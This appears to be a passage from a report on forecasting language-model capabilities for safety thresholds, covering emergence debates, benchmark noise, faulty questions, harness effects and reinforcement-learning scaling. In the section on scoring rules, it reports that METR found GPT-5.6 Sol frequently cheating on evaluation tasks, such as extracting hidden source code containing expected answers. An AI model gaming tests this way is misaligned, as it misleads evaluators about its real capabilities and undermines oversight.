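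For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting it to a probability cannot change a rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total for all the answer options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong cut it further.

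The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the correlations fell in the expected order for each combination of benchmark, model family and summary statistic. The order held in at least 82.4% of combinations for one standard measure of correlation, 85.6% for a second and 90.4% for a third.

Accuracy becomes harder to forecast when it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct answer to a four-option question. It is marked correct if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A larger model can even put more probability on the correct answer than a smaller model does and still miss a question that the smaller model got right.

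| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | −3.91 | −3.00 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong answer | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 40% | 40% |
| Mark | Correct | Wrong |

The larger model has learned which answers are plausible, but not yet how to tell the best two apart. In the real data, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers also tended to rise together with compute, but for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. To forecast accuracy from likelihoods, one would also have to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether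 that is possible.

They report correlations, not forecast errors in points. They had the scores of all the models from the start and did not run hindcasts, and they tested only multiple-choice questions scored by likelihood. They argue that shifts between wrong answers do not cancel out when a benchmark averages over many questions, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. That may be true when a shift affects many questions in the same direction, but unrelated shifts on separate questions should partly cancel. This would help explain why Bhagia and colleagues had fairly small errors on whole benchmarks. The problem is likely to be worst when a developer measures a capability with few questions.

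### The dispute over sharp transitions

Researchers disagree about whether steep transitions reflect sudden changes in the models or the way testers score them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above it.

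One case shows how a forecaster can misread a flat curve. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the language model GPT-3 scored at chance with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later scored above chance with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which showed that greater scale was enough.

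Transitions also occur at different amounts of training compute in different model families. In Wei and colleagues' results, three-digit arithmetic appeared at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in GPT-3 and at about 10^23 in Google's LaMDA. This gap of 0.7 decades is more than twice the standard deviation in the worked example, but each family had too few model sizes to locate its transition precisely.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the metric creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then the chance of an exact match is roughly:

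Accuracy ≈ p^L

As p, the probability of getting each token right, rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the score seems to jump suddenly even though the model improves smoothly.

They tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept exact matching but added test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and whether a multiple-choice answer was right or wrong.

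Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still near random. But they point out that partial credit does not explain jumps on classification tasks, and that they could not use the smooth loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise.

Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, report that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value, whether or not the metric is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, though these are very different from a dangerous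 capability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

The metric explanation is convincing for exact-match scores on long answers, which are a large part of the original evidence, but it does not account for every case. It also does not remove the forecasting problem, because a capability threshold may concern a result that only counts when it is complete. For example, a cyberattack that fails at its last step is still a failure, even if the model's performance on the earlier steps improved smoothly.

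### When a smooth proxy helps

A developer can forecast a smooth quantity, such as the probability of each correct token, and then convert it to the score that matters. This helps only if the developer knows the conversion, which can be steep. For example, a hypothetical task might have 100 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A success rate of 98% per step gives a 13% chance of finishing, and 99% gives 37%. A one-point error in the per-step rate therefore becomes an error of about 23 points in the score.

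The formula p^L also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is false. With five tokens and an average success rate of 90% on each, independent errors give an accuracy of 59%. If the model instead gets all five tokens right or all five wrong, depending on whether it uses the right method, accuracy is 90%. A developer who assumed independence would then underestimate the model's accuracy by 31 percentage points.

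A smooth proxy can still be hard to predict. The 2023 paper turned sharp jumps into smooth curves by using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. In the later study of twelve benchmarks, the Brier score did little or nothing to restore the correlation with compute, because it too depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. The relationship between loss and score can also differ between the pilot runs and the target run. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental setup can alter this relationship so much that the fitted formula no longer applies.

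Developers can more directly measure very low success rates. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a 2024 method that estimates the probability of solving each problem at very fine resolution and can predict it from small models. In the worked example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP succeeds about once in 400 attempts, and one trained with 10^23 FLOP about once in 22,000. Both models score essentially zero on an ordinary test, but a developer who measured their success rates by repeated sampling could calculate the slope of 4 and the midpoint of 25.5.

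That calculation depends on the curve staying logistic far down its tail. It also needs many samples and, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, answers that a tester can verify. An automatic check may be available for tasks such as software exploits, but usually not for advice on a laboratory procedure.

### Two groups of outcomes across seeds

All of these methods assume that models of the same size and recipe will have similar scores, which may not be true near a transition. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the scores formed two groups, one from models that had learned the general method and one from models that had not.

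As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly, and a developer who trains one model per size would tend to see this jump. The average score and the proportion of successful runs mostly changed gradually. Some runs succeeded at sizes below the jump, so a single failed pilot run does not show that a model of that size is too small to have the ability.

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy, then continued training it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more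 than 20%, every copy scored around or above that level.

The split also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, so right-or-wrong marking did not cause it. A statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). But the training losses of the 80 copies formed one smooth group, so an accurate forecast of training loss would not have predicted which group a copy would join on the exam.

This experiment is limited evidence about frontier models. The lower group had failed to learn the answer format, which is different from lacking knowledge, and the copies shared most of their original training. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B did not split at the 10% mixture. However, the important scale is the one at which a given ability is just becoming learnable, and for a difficult ability that could be the scale of the target run.

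Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation without resetting any layers. They examined ten seeds at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task of repeating an earlier pattern, some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. The ability appeared abruptly and at different points in training, though earlier on average in larger models.

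The sharp rise in accuracy coincided with the model learning which parts of the text to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the rise, they recovered most of the ability. Each of their main tests used a single prompt, so a benchmark of many varied questions would show a more gradual rise. For a narrow capability, though, a poor result partway through the target run is weak evidence about how the finished model will perform.

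A single interval around the mean is a poor forecast when scores fall into two separate groups. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a target run has an 80% chance of scoring about 5% and a 20% chance of scoring about 80%, with standard deviations of 2 and 5 points within the two groups. The mean is 20%, but almost no run would score near it. A 90% interval calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations runs from −30% to 70%, and about 20% of runs would score above it instead of the intended 5%.

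The correct one-sided 95% limit for this mixture is 83%, but it is sensitive to the chance of success. The limit is still 80% if that chance is 10%, and drops to about 10% if it is 4%. A developer would need roughly 100 runs of the same model to distinguish those two chances reliably. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the probability of success and the score of a successful run separately, which is more informative. If a successful run would cross the capability threshold, the decision depends on how large a probability of success the developer is willing to accept.

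### Early detection by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can make a transition appear in models that a developer already has. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models start to score above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so with less pretraining compute, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the transition occurs at an even higher loss.

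They model performance as flat at chance until the pretraining loss falls to a certain point, the elbow, and as a straight rise below it. They then fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data and fit the position of the elbow as a function of the number of examples n:

elbow(n) = k·(log n)^a + b

To forecast the ordinary model without fine-tuning, they extend the formula down to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain.

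Snell and colleagues fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted elbow was within 0.1 nats, the usual unit of loss, of the true one. They then removed the more advanced checkpoints to see how early the prediction still worked.

| Benchmark | Furthest successful prediction, as a multiple of the compute used |
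|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammatical judgements) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

Snell and colleagues contrast these short leads with the 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on tasks where the smaller models already performed above chance. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated further than a fourfold lead would cover. The method is better suited to testing a company's previous large model before the company trains its next one.

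The standard for success was also generous. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored near zero. They predicted that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they equate with about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold change in model size. No larger Llama 2 model exists to test the prediction. On the four original benchmarks, many errors were well below 0.1 nats, but one GSM8K prediction failed even though an earlier one, made with less compute, had succeeded.

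The estimated uncertainty had a longer tail towards later emergence. For a capability threshold, a transition that comes later than forecast is safer than one that comes earlier, but four benchmarks are too few to show that early transitions are rare.

Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused or brings out an ability the model already has. If the model already has the ability, the ordinary test missed it because the elicitation was too weak, and the developer should compare the fine-tuned score with the capability threshold as well as use it to forecast the next model.

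## Noise from test questions, checkpoints and random seeds

Even where scores rise gradually with compute, two tests of the same training recipe will rarely give exactly the same score. The variation has several sources, each of which needs its own remedy: the choice of questions, the answers the model happened to generate, the wording of the prompts, the grading method, the checkpoint tested, and the random seed used in training.

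| Source of noise | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Choice of questions | More independent questions |
| Sampled answers | More questions, or several answers to each question |
| Prompt wording | Averaging over several wordings |
| Grading method | Comparison with other methods, but not repetition |
| Checkpoint | Averaging over late checkpoints |
| Training seed | More training runs |

### Questions and sampled answers

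If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 50% accuracy, that is about 7 points with 198 questions and about 3 points with 1,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. The formula fails when a model gets no answers right, because it then gives a standard error of zero.

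Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error then describes how well the score measures the underlying skill. Miller divides the variance of the score into two parts:

Var(score) = (V₁ + V₂/K)/n

V₁ is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions, since some questions are harder than others. V₂ is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. Using more questions reduces both parts, but collecting more answers per question reduces only the V₂ part.

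In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so V₁ is 1/12 and V₂ is 1/6. With 198 questions, the 95% half-width is 7.0 points for one answer per question and 4.9 for four. Collecting more answers per question can't reduce it below 4.0, but asking four times as many questions once each would reduce it to 3.5.

A tester could instead set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against this. In a true-or-false version of the example, a temperature of zero removes V₂ but triples V₁, which leaves the total unchanged. In another version, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off on the coding benchmark CRUXEval, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8.

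### Clustered questions

The simple formula is too optimistic when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

√(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

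Miller calculated both simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics questions into ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. A test of dangerous capabilities with many questions about a few procedures could have the same problem.

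### Paired comparisons

A developer may want to know whether a new model is more capable than an earlier one that was safely below the threshold. If both models answer the same questions, the tester can calculate the difference on each question, which removes much of the noise from question difficulty:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to do worse on the same questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, or by 8 points with pairing. Pairing and averaging over many answers together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

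Miller also calculates the smallest difference between two models that a paired test can detect 80% of the time. With 198 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success, this difference is about 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 points with ten. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, assuming that pairing cuts the variance between questions by a third, but a correlation of 0.5 would halve it.) A test of this size would therefore often miss a five-point gain.

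### Prompts and graders

Repeated sampling also does not remove errors caused by the test's design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats equivalent prompt wordings as a random sample, so averaging over several reduces the noise. The choice of temperature or scoring method affects every result in a test, and a tester can detect its effect only by trying alternatives. The same is true of the test harness, the software that runs the model through the benchmark.

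In one experiment in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature of a language model that graded other models' work altered its agreement with the correct marks by at most 0.6 points, but replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The size of the format effect varied with the grader and the model under test, as did its direction on hard questions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that model graders of essays were consistent, but each had its own tendency to be too harsh or too lenient. It concludes that repeating the grading makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

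### Training seeds

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much scores vary between training runs. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the models' starting values. They kept the data order fixed, so their results leave out the noise that comes from changing it. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, calculated the standard deviation between seeds at each checkpoint, and averaged the 21 values.

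The table compares this seed noise with the standard error from the number of questions, calculated by dividing their 95% half-widths by 1.96.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error from questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
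| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, completing the text | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

In Madaan and colleagues' results, the standard deviation across seeds is larger than the standard error on five of the 14 tests, including BIG-Bench Hard and the standard version of MMLU. They conclude that seed noise is generally well below the 95% interval, but they compare one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors.

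Seed noise can be even larger in fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that training variance was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

A longer test removes only some of the noise from random seeds. A new seed changes which questions the model gets right, and those changes largely average out over many questions. But a new seed can also make the model better or worse overall, and only more training runs average that out. Near a steep transition in performance, the runs' scores may form two separate groups.

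### Late checkpoints as a substitute

Few developers can afford to train ten copies of a large model. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead measuring how much scores vary between the last checkpoints of a single run. It defines noise as the standard deviation of those scores divided by their mean. For models with 1 billion parameters, ARC Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints.

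To test the substitute, they trained ten models of that size with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated closely with noise from starting values (R² of 0.82) and from data order (R² of 0.86). Benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints therefore tend to vary more between seeds, but the two standard deviations may not be equal. A developer who wants to use checkpoint noise in a prediction interval should first compare its size with seed noise on small models.

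Estimating the noise also takes enough checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues report that on 34 of 39 benchmarks or groups of benchmarks, an estimate from 20 checkpoints was within 20% of the reference value at least 95% of the time. But they drew those 20 from the same 30 checkpoints they used to calculate the reference value. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 checkpoints would be within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time.

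### How noise enters the forecast twice

Noise in the pilot scores shifts the fitted curve, and noise in the target run's score shifts the result used to check the forecast. If the two are independent, their variances add:

Var(forecast error) = Var(forecast) + Var(target score)

If scores rose in a straight line, as in the earlier five-run example, the forecast at 10^23 FLOP would be a weighted sum of the pilot scores, with weights of −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 from the smallest run to the largest. The squares of these weights add up to 3.8, so noise in the pilot runs contributes 3.8 times as much variance as equal noise in the target run.

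If all the models answer the same questions, their errors are not independent, and the formula needs another term:

Var(forecast error) = Var(forecast) + Var(target score) − 2Cov(forecast, target score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the choice of questions adds noise of 2 points to each score and all other sources add 3 points. If each model answered a different set of questions, the standard deviation of the forecast error would be √(4.8 × (2² + 3²)), or 7.9 points. If they all answer the same questions, and an unusually easy set raises every score equally, the forecast rises by as much as the target score because the weights add up to 1. The question noise then cancels, and the standard deviation falls to √(4.8 × 3²), or 6.6 points.

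The cancellation helps in forecasting the score but not the underlying ability. An unusually hard set of questions would make every model look less capable than it is, and underestimating capability is the unsafe direction. Neither a hindcast on the same questions nor the scatter of the pilot runs around the fitted curve would reveal this error, because all the scores shift together. Wang makes the same objection to error bars based only on the spread between seeds or checkpoints. To set an upper bound on ability, the developer has to add the question noise back.

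The cancellation is also incomplete in practice. Small pilot runs may differ from one another mainly on easy questions that the target run always gets right, while the target run's score depends on hard questions that every pilot run gets wrong.

### Does noise predict forecast error?

Heineman and colleagues used Bhagia and colleagues' pilot runs to forecast the performance of the 13B model, the larger of the two target runs, on 30 benchmarks. They measured noise over that model's last 30 checkpoints. Noisier benchmarks tended to have larger forecast errors (R = 0.653), but noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error. They argue that an error smaller than the target's own noise is partly luck, so a single accurate hindcast on a noisy benchmark is weak evidence for the method.

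A developer needs a warning before training the target model, so they have to measure noise in a pilot run. Bhagia and colleagues did this for ten benchmarks, using the last ten checkpoints of their largest pilot model. For their 7B target run, they report a correlation of 0.821 between noise in the loss and the error from the second stage of the forecast alone, where they converted the target's actual loss to accuracy. For the error of the complete two-stage forecast, their published values give a correlation of only about 0.3. The second-stage correlation also drops to about 0.3 when one benchmark, Winogrande, is left out. Pilot noise can help identify benchmarks that will be hard to forecast, but it is not a reliable estimate of the error.

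### Reducing the noise

Heineman and colleagues tested three ways of making benchmarks more useful for forecasting, one of which was to keep only the subtasks with a high signal-to-noise ratio, where signal is the spread of scores between different models. Together, 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full exam and gave a less noisy score for the target model. Predictions of which training data would work better at larger scale were also 2.6 percentage points more accurate with these subjects. Some of the discarded subjects probably had faulty questions, since ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a developer should not discard a subject from a safety test just because it is noisy, since it may be the one that matters for the threshold.

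Averaging the last checkpoints of each pilot run reduced forecast error on 20 of 30 benchmarks. The error in forecasting the average over all 30 fell from 1.03% to 0.86% of the true value. The effect varied widely by benchmark. The error fell from 7.46% to 3.85% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but rose from 7.71% to 8.85% on HumanEval.

These figures already include the third change, which replaces accuracy with bits-per-byte, a measure of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Heineman and colleagues found that forecast error was lower with bits-per-byte than with the usual scores on 73.3% of benchmarks. The error fell from 23.6% to 1.0% on MBPP, a coding test, but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test. The developer still has to convert a bits-per-byte forecast to accuracy, which is risky near a steep transition.

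Changing the question format can also help, as it did for the small models of Bhagia and colleagues. The models that Madaan and colleagues trained never rose above chance on MMLU when they had to choose a letter, but their scores rose steadily and varied less between seeds when they completed the text instead. Across 70 models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92, so the completion format may be a useful proxy for small pilot runs.

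### Faulty test questions

More sampling does not correct the error from questions with a wrong answer key or a faulty automatic test. Repeated answers to such a question receive the same wrong mark, and more questions from the same source will tend to contain the same proportion of faults, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, shows how large this error can be. A model passes a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI selected the problems using three expert reviews of each. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls the ability to complete such tasks a key component of one of the company's risk levels for model autonomy.

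OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that were missing from the description, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that were not part of the described task.

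About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading score at the time, 80.9%, would mean that the model had solved 97% of the sound problems. A developer who fitted a curve with a ceiling of 100% would then underestimate how capable the models already were.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. This contamination raises scores without a matching increase in ability, so the overall direction of the error is unclear. The audit also covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it could not measure how many of the other problems accept incorrect solutions.

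OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but then found similar faults in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. A review assisted by AI agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones.

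The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, sound tasks can account for at most about 70 points of that score, and at least about 10 points must come from broken tasks. That is more than three times the 95% sampling half-width of 2.9 points. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

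## What small pilot runs leave out: post-training, tools and test-time compute

Pilot runs usually produce base models, which have only been pretrained, and the forecast is for a larger base model trained by the same recipe. Better tests and more training seeds make this forecast more precise, but capability thresholds apply to the finished system. Before release, the developer trains the base model further, connects it to tools and lets it reason at length before answering. Any of these steps can raise a score by more than the width of the prediction interval.

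### The steps after the pilot runs

| Step | Can a developer measure its effect on small models? |
|---|---|
| New architecture | Largely, through the loss, if the data stay the same and each model is well tuned |
| New pretraining data | Partly, but the developer has to refit the curve from loss to score |
| Fine-tuning | Partly, on tasks that small models can begin to learn |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly, on tasks where small models sometimes succeed |
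| Tools and scaffolding | Rarely; the previous large model is a better test |
| Longer reasoning or more attempts | Rarely, for the same reason |

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ, as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. A developer who changes the data can no longer rely on this. Changing the architecture causes a different problem, because small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). In models with 4 to 34 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried four settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Pilot runs of a new architecture may therefore mislead if the developer keeps the old settings.

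Scaffolding is the software that gives a model its prompts, memory and tools. A model too weak to use a tool gains nothing from it, so tests on small models are a poor guide to how much scaffolding will help a large one. Large models can gain a great deal. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

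### One model, two scores

A similar gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference came mainly from the harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

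| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the run that scored 62.7%, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness tests a model with the features its developer built for it. For a capability threshold, the higher score matters more, since it is closer to what a user could obtain. But a developer tracking progress over time has to use the same harness throughout. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with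 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) allows a rough test of whether the developer could have corrected the forecast by measuring the harness's effect on the earlier model and adding it. In July, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the conversation instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Adding those 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives about 88%, 11 points below its Provider Adapter score at the same reasoning effort. The comparison is imperfect because the Astra scores come from a different set of games and OpenAI wrote its own harness. Still, the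 earlier measurement would have accounted for most of the gain, though the forecast would have remained too low, which is the unsafe direction.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

A test result can also depend on what the tester counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

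METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates, because it accounts for uncertainty under one scoring rule but not for the choice of rule. No rule is clearly right, because counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it solved the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so pilot models tested with other prompts might not reveal the problem.

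METR nevertheless judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, so it did not need a usable interval for the time horizon.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers that it produces itself, instead of training it to imitate examples. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model the pass rate R as an S-shaped function of the compute C spent on this stage:

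R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters. When they extended the curve to 100,000 GPU-hours, it closely matched the actual results.

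This is a short extrapolation compared with those in pretraining, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with few problems per training step, scores on other benchmarks stagnated while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. Khatri and colleagues also repeated one recipe three times and report a margin of ±0.02 on the ceiling. If 0.02 is the standard deviation, a 95% prediction interval for the ceiling of a fourth run would extend about 0.10 (10 percentage points) either way.

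The ceiling is especially hard to estimate from early training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps of two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the early results almost equally well. Later, the version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the version trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but less so for coding and planning.

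Extrapolating to twice the compute is not far enough to show how much the choice of formula matters. In an invented example, the pass rate rises from 30% towards a ceiling of 70%, B is 1, and the developer has data from half of C_mid to twice C_mid. Over that range, a line that is straight in log compute and has the same slope as the S-shaped curve at the midpoint differs from the curve by at most 0.3 points. The gap grows to 2 points at twice the largest fitted compute and 12 points at ten times.

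In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the share of puzzles that a model solved. Models with more pretraining also improved faster, and a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same pattern. A developer could therefore use a forecast of pretraining loss to predict the score after reinforcement learning. But a program can check a chess move exactly, and many dangerous capabilities can't be checked that way.

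The omitted stage may also grow with scale. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased.

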